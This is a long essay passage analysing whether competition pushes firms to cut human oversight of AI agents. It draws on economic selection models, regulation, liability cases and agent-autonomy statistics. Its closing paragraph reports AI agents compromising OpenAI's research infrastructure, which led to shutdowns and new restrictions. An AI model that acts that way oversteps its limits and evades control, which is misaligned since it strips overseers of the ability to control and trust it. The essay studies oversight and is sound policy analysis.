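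Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral version without payments, removing two agents at random each round. Accuracy drifted up from 38% to 67%. The change wasn't statistically significant, but it suggests that rewriting instructions may by itself make agents more careful, which could explain some of the improvement in the first market. The collapse in the second market is more convincing because it went against this drift.

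The experiment used one model, one kind of task and agents that never traded with each other. Each market also charged for only one thing, whereas real customers usually care about both cost and accuracy. Neither market put a price on human attention, so the results don't test claim B directly, but they do suggest how it could go wrong. If agents that stop to consult a person also tend to be more careful in other ways, buyers who choose the agent that interrupts least may unintentionally get a less careful one. The arithmetic doesn't show whether those traits go together in current agents.

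The results support claim C less strongly. Pilgrim and colleagues compare their cheap and useless agents to the selfish agents that Hendrycks describes, because both spread at other people's expense. But none of their agents was pursuing its own interests, and a customer who checked the answers would have stopped paying for them.

### How slowly markets sort firms

The simulated market changed its agents almost completely in 25 rounds. Markets for real investments and products usually take much longer. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) found that when investors have the same preferences, those with incorrect beliefs eventually lose out, but that with realistic numbers the process is "excessively slow". Even slight differences in preferences could let an irrational investor dominate.

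Yan's investors are mistaken only about the economy's average growth rate. *Market Selection and Welfare in a Multi-asset Economy* (Fedyk, Heyerdahl-Larsen and Walden, 2013) found much faster selection in a market with many assets. An investor who misjudges expected returns by 20% loses almost 95% of their wealth in about 25 years, or roughly 11% a year. The coin example helps explain the difference. If the mistaken investor bet on ten independent coins each round and was equally wrong about each, the relative entropy would be ten times as large.

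By the same reasoning, markets should select against some kinds of excessive delegation much faster than others. If an agent wrongly refuses one refund in twenty, its owner has thousands of small losses to learn from. One catastrophic error in a million requests may cost the owner as much on average, but the first could take years to occur.

Large differences in efficiency also persist among ordinary firms. Chad Syverson's survey *What Determines Productivity?* (2011) reports that in a typical American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes almost twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th. The firm that reviews every refund spends $2.40 per request and its rival spends $1.60, a ratio of 1.5, which is a smaller disadvantage than many manufacturers have survived.

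Markets select on profit, which depends on demand as well as efficiency. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson examined this in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* (2008), using data on makers of simple products such as concrete and sugar. Because they could see quantities and prices separately, they could distinguish efficient plants from those that charged more. Both efficiency and demand affected which plants survived. An inefficient plant with loyal customers can therefore outlast an efficient one that struggles to sell its output.

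A simple calculation shows how much the size of the advantage matters. Suppose firms that delegate have 10% of a market and grow faster than the rest by g a year, with continuous compounding. The ratio of their sales to everyone else's starts at 1 to 9 and has to reach 1 to 1, so it must grow ninefold:

years from 10% to 50% of the market = ln(9) / g ≈ 2.2 / g

With an advantage of 2% a year this takes about 110 years. With 20% it takes 11.

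The refund example could produce either figure, depending on how much it costs to expand. At a price of $3, the delegating firm earns 80 cents more profit per request than the reviewing firm. Suppose both reinvest all their profits. If capacity for one more request a year costs $40, the delegating firm grows 2 percentage points a year faster, and if it costs $4, 20 points faster. Computing capacity is fairly cheap to add, which supports the higher figure, but new customers may not be cheap to attract.

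A process that takes 110 years is nearly irrelevant to AI policy. Over that time firms would replace their agents many times, and wages, prices and the cost of errors would all change, so a small advantage today is weak evidence of which firms will dominate. An 11-year process is more relevant. Selection among agents can be faster still, because a customer can replace an agent in an afternoon without waiting for any firm to grow or fail. Claim B could therefore come true long before the process described in claim A has had much effect.

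### Firms that can afford to be careful

Established firms often have enough slack to do something less profitable for years. If the reviewing firm matched a rival's price of $2.20, it would lose $200,000 a year on a million requests, and savings of $2 million would cover that loss for ten years. It may not have to match the price if its customers have built their systems around its service and switching would be expensive. Years of records on past refunds might also help it identify the riskiest requests, so it could review only those and cut most of its review costs.

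A careful firm can survive through patience, as the mistaken investor did in the coin example. Owners who accept lower returns for a while can keep human oversight after less patient owners would have dropped it. The same tolerance for lower returns can also protect an established firm that delegates recklessly.

AI developers sometimes use such slack too. OpenAI spent about six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, which a company pushed close to bankruptcy by competition could hardly have done. But six months is a short delay, and delaying a release is different from requiring human approval of an agent's actions. The example shows that a leading developer had some room for caution then, but it is little evidence of how much remains.

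### Copying instead of bankruptcy

Defenders of the selection argument can answer most of this evidence about speed by pointing out, as Alchian did, that firms can copy a profitable practice, so it can spread without slower firms having to close. Suppose that 10% of firms delegate and a tenth of the rest switch each year. More than half will be delegating within six years, even if every firm grows at the same rate and none goes bankrupt. Persistent productivity gaps show that copying is often harder than this, since much of what makes a plant efficient is hard to see or reproduce. But dropping an approval step is probably among the easier things to copy, especially if a firm can buy the same agent as its rival.

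But copying doesn't ensure that the practice is sound. De Long and colleagues compared two ways new investors, like a pension fund looking for a money manager, might choose a strategy. If newcomers copy whoever had the highest recent returns, optimistic noise traders keep a share of the market whenever dividends are uncertain, and under some conditions take nearly all of it. If newcomers also consider how much risk earlier investors took, the noise traders' share shrinks toward zero. De Long and colleagues thought the first kind of copying was more realistic, because people tend to credit high returns to skill.

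Managers who copy a delegating firm may likewise mistake its luck for good judgment. Copying can therefore spread excessive delegation much faster than bankruptcies would correct it. Copying can also reduce delegation if a well-known firm suffers an expensive failure and its rivals hurry to bring back human checks. Their speed would depend on whether they still employed anyone who knew how to review the agent's work.

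## Whether customers, regulators and liability reward human oversight

Careless delegation puts a firm at a competitive disadvantage only to the extent that the firm pays for its agents' mistakes. In the refund example, the delegating firm had lower costs than the firm that reviews everything as long as each mistake cost it less than $250. Customers who leave after a bad decision, courts that award damages and regulators that impose fines all raise that cost. If they raise it enough, competition favors supervised AI and claim A is false.

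### Technologies that grew safer under competition

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor develop this objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They predict that people will stay in control mainly because of market forces, since poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. Their main example is self-driving cars. Waymo was more cautious than its rivals, had the best safety record and was more successful. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Cruise fell behind after losing its license.

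Four or five companies are a small sample, but the lost license makes it plausible that safety caused at least some of the difference. The example supports the view that competition rewards safe AI, but not necessarily supervised AI. Accidents put companies at a disadvantage, and Waymo, which sells rides in driverless cars, avoided them without having a person approve each turn. By the same logic, the winning refund firm will be one that makes few mistakes, whether it uses reviewers or a better agent.

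Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power, which both became much safer while companies competed. Airlines depend on passengers who care about safety, and a safety failure can ruin an airline. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed Pan Am's poor security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy, even counting the accidents, although critics had predicted that competing operators would cut corners to build cheap reactors.

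Customers can't have done much to make nuclear power safe, since households don't know which reactor their electricity comes from. Regulation did more, and Boudry and Friederich note that some analysts think the rules became strict enough to hold the industry back. Aviation supports the objection better, but it also shows oversight shrinking. Airliners lost their navigators and flight engineers as automation improved, and they still have two pilots largely because regulators require them.

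Boudry and Friederich concede two differences between these technologies and AI. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, while AI has so many uses that nobody can list the possible failures in advance. Engineers also understand reactors and aircraft much better than they understand deep learning systems. Boudry and Friederich don't think either difference would make AI selfish, partly because a technology with many uses has to pass many kinds of test. That is a reasonable defense against claim C, but it helps less against claims A and B, because regulators will struggle to penalize failures they haven't thought of.

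Narayanan and Kapoor give recommendation algorithms as a counterexample of their own. People usually know whom to blame for a car crash, but it is very hard to trace a social harm to a recommendation algorithm. TikTok pushed its competitors toward feeds that rely more on such algorithms, and neither customers nor regulators did much to stop the shift. Earlier races to the bottom in meatpacking, mining and steamboats similarly occurred because companies could leave others to bear the cost of poor safety. Regulation ended those races by making the companies bear that cost.

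Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with the selection argument about requiring a person to approve every action. They expect that in most settings the person will end up approving actions without properly checking them, or the firm will lose to a less safe competitor. They put their hopes in lighter controls, such as monitoring, audits, limits on what an agent can access, and agents that pass uncertain cases to a person. The refund firm that reviews only the riskiest tenth of requests uses such a control.

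In that example, which uses invented figures, having people review the riskiest tenth of requests costs 20 cents per request, averaged over all requests, and stops 64% of mistakes. It is therefore better than no review once a mistake costs the firm more than about $31. Reviewing the rest costs another $1.80 per request and stops another 16% of mistakes, so it isn't worthwhile until a mistake costs about $1,125. When a mistake costs between those two amounts, competition favors human review of the riskiest requests but not of every request.

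### What customers pay for

Customers often say they want to deal with people. When the research firm Gartner surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023, 64% said they would prefer that companies didn't use AI in customer service. But they didn't have to give anything up to say so, and their actual choices favor people less consistently.

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs. Of the applicants who could choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI over a human recruiter. This shows that people will talk to an AI system, but because human recruiters still decided whom to hire, it doesn't show whether they would accept its judgment.

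An older experiment on actual purchases points the other way. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as much as skilled human staff, but when they identified themselves at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. These customers acted on a preference for people only when they knew they were talking to a chatbot. Chatbots have improved a lot since 2019, so the effect may be much smaller now.

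In 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that the focus on cost had hurt quality, and the company started hiring human agents again so that customers could always reach one. The assistant still handled most conversations. Klarna's customers apparently valued being able to escalate a problem to a human, which is much cheaper to provide than a human check on every answer.

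None of this evidence measures how much more a buyer will pay for human review of an AI system's decisions, which the refund example depends on. The buyer is also often not the person who suffers from a mistake. Online shops choose the refund service, but shoppers lose the money when the agent wrongly refuses them, and they may not even realize that the refusal was a mistake. A quality that nobody pays for can disappear without anyone wanting that result, as in the simulated market of Pilgrim and colleagues.

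### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against trusting it automatically, override its output and stop it. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and grading exams. An agent that handles refunds for online shops would not normally count as high-risk.

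The article mostly requires that people be able to intervene, not that they approve each decision. An AI system could rank thousands of job applicants without human approval and still comply, provided that competent staff could understand and overrule it. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

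These duties were due to take effect in August 2026. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus moved the date to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as elevators. Technical standards weren't ready, but companies had also lobbied for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause. Moving abroad is less useful to firms than lobbying, because the Act also covers foreign companies if people in the EU use their systems' output.

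Some industry-specific rules do require a human decision. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. The rule still lets health insurers approve care automatically. It requires human review where a mistake would do the most harm to patients, much as the refund firm assigns its reviewers to the riskiest requests.

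Requiring a human decision doesn't ensure that anyone thinks about it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed that account. A similar problem affects Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asks users before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users who constantly click "approve" stop paying close attention, and calls this "approval fatigue".

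Competition can push firms to make human review superficial. If a firm cuts its reviews from three minutes to ten seconds, the cost of each falls from $2 to 11 cents, and the firm can still truthfully tell a regulator that a person decided every case. A competitor that keeps doing careful reviews then has higher costs and no obvious benefit. To prevent this, a regulator would have to check whether reviewers catch mistakes, perhaps by planting some.

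Medicine offers some support for the objection. The Mayo Clinic uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but Prospect reported in 2025 that the clinic had 55% more radiologists than when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training them. Licensing rules and the threat of malpractice suits may have helped keep radiologists in work. Growing demand for scans could also explain the increase, and the figures don't separate the two explanations.

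Military buyers may want autonomy because jamming the radio link can disable a drone that has to wait for an operator's approval. The AI Act exempts military systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor exclude them from their analysis. US policy calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force but doesn't require a person to approve every target. Armies also have strong reasons to want weapons that obey orders, so military demand supports claim B much better than claim C.

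### Who pays when an agent errs

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement discounts. It replied that passengers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. This contradicted the airline's policy, and Air Canada refused to pay. It argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

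The tribunal's decision against Air Canada doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that a firm can't escape responsibility by blaming its agent. The tribunal faulted the airline for not taking reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate, and didn't ask whether a person should have checked the answer. Such liability gives firms a reason to reduce mistakes, which they can do by improving the agent, narrowing its job or hiring reviewers.

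Most people also don't go to a tribunal over a small sum. Suppose only one customer in twenty pursues a $150 mistake. The average mistake then costs the refund firm $7.50 in claims, far below the $31 at which even selective review pays for itself. Lost business could make up the difference, but only if customers notice the mistakes and can easily switch.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will apply to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so injured people can claim compensation for a defect without proving negligence. Courts can also presume that a product is defective if its complexity makes the defect too hard to prove. The directive could encourage developers to build agents that stop and ask before doing something dangerous, which would work against claim B. But it covers death, injury, damage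 to property and loss of personal data, not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a shopper whose refund an agent wrongly refused. The European Commission also proposed a law to make negligence claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

In January 2026 the insurance data company Verisk introduced optional clauses that let US insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Without cover, a large firm has a strong incentive to be careful because it could lose a lot. A small firm's incentive may be weaker because it can't lose more than it has. If each request carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $1 million error, the average cost per request is $1 for a firm that can pay in full but 20 cents for a firm with only $200,000, and the people harmed bear the rest.

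Some insurers sell separate cover for AI. Armilla, for example, offers policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London that pay out if an AI system performs worse than expected. Insurers could charge lower premiums for such policies when humans review the system's work, but they could equally do so for an agent that works well without review.

Courts don't award damages for harm that nobody can trace to a particular firm, and insurers don't charge firms for the risk of it. Nobody can sue over the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because each firm contributes only a little to it and may not harm any identifiable person.

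### How much autonomy firms give their agents

Firms still closely supervised most of their AI agents in 2025. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the developers of 86 agents in regular or pilot use. They found that 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% of the developers relied mainly on people to evaluate the agents' work. Even when agents served outside customers, a human expert typically checked the final output.

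This evidence for the objection is weaker than it looks, because the developers limited their agents mainly for being unreliable. Only 12% said they were using agents to reduce risk, while 72% wanted to save hours of human work. If firms supervise agents because the agents make mistakes, we should expect supervision to decrease as the agents improve. Pan and colleagues also recruited largely through professional networks and events, and they warn against treating their figures as estimates for all agents.

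The teams interviewed said that running an agent cost almost nothing compared with paying experts, which makes human review a conspicuous expense. As agents become more reliable, even selective review gets harder to justify. If the refund agent made only one mistake per thousand requests, reviewing the riskiest tenth would save money only if a mistake cost more than about $312. At $150 per mistake, the firm with no reviewers would have the lowest costs.

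Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the longest 0.1% of Claude Code's uninterrupted working periods grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The typical period stayed at around 45 seconds. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

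Users also supervise differently as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced approval with monitoring, as Narayanan and Kapoor hope. How well this works depends on whether users notice problems in time, which the interruption rate doesn't measure.

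Among the agents that Anthropic's customers build, 73% of actions appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%). Anthropic used Claude to classify the actions and often couldn't see what happened to an agent's output afterwards, so the true level of oversight could be higher or lower.

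People have kept more control over goals than over methods. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, and each instruction led to around ten actions by the agent.

The tasks are also getting bigger. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) estimates that by May, about a quarter of individual users of its Codex agent had given it at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday, up from less than one before June. Even if researchers spent all their time supervising agents, they would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent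 work.

Agents still often need help with long tasks. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Performance also varies widely by type of work. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours on their own, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

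The figure most favorable to the objection comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which says that in October 2026 about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code. The figure covers only one point in time, and the human involvement it counts could range from a single instruction to hours of joint work.

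*Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes a Google project in which the model worked unattended for 11 hours to make a large program faster. Human reviewers then accepted two of its changes and rejected four. The project shows that a long task may need little supervision until the end, but the reviewers could still reject the model's work.

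Google DeepMind has since let agents decide which experiments to run with a share of its computing budget, according to *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026). The lab hasn't disclosed how large that share is. Faisal also reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has said people will keep oversight. These statements can both be true if people set the budget and check the results while agents choose the experiments.

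AI companies do tighten control when mistakes have serious consequences. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also added monitoring and restricted what agents could access, but it didn't go back to having people approve every action. In August it placed further restrictions on its Astra model, and within a week other models were using about 85% of the computing power that Astra had lost.
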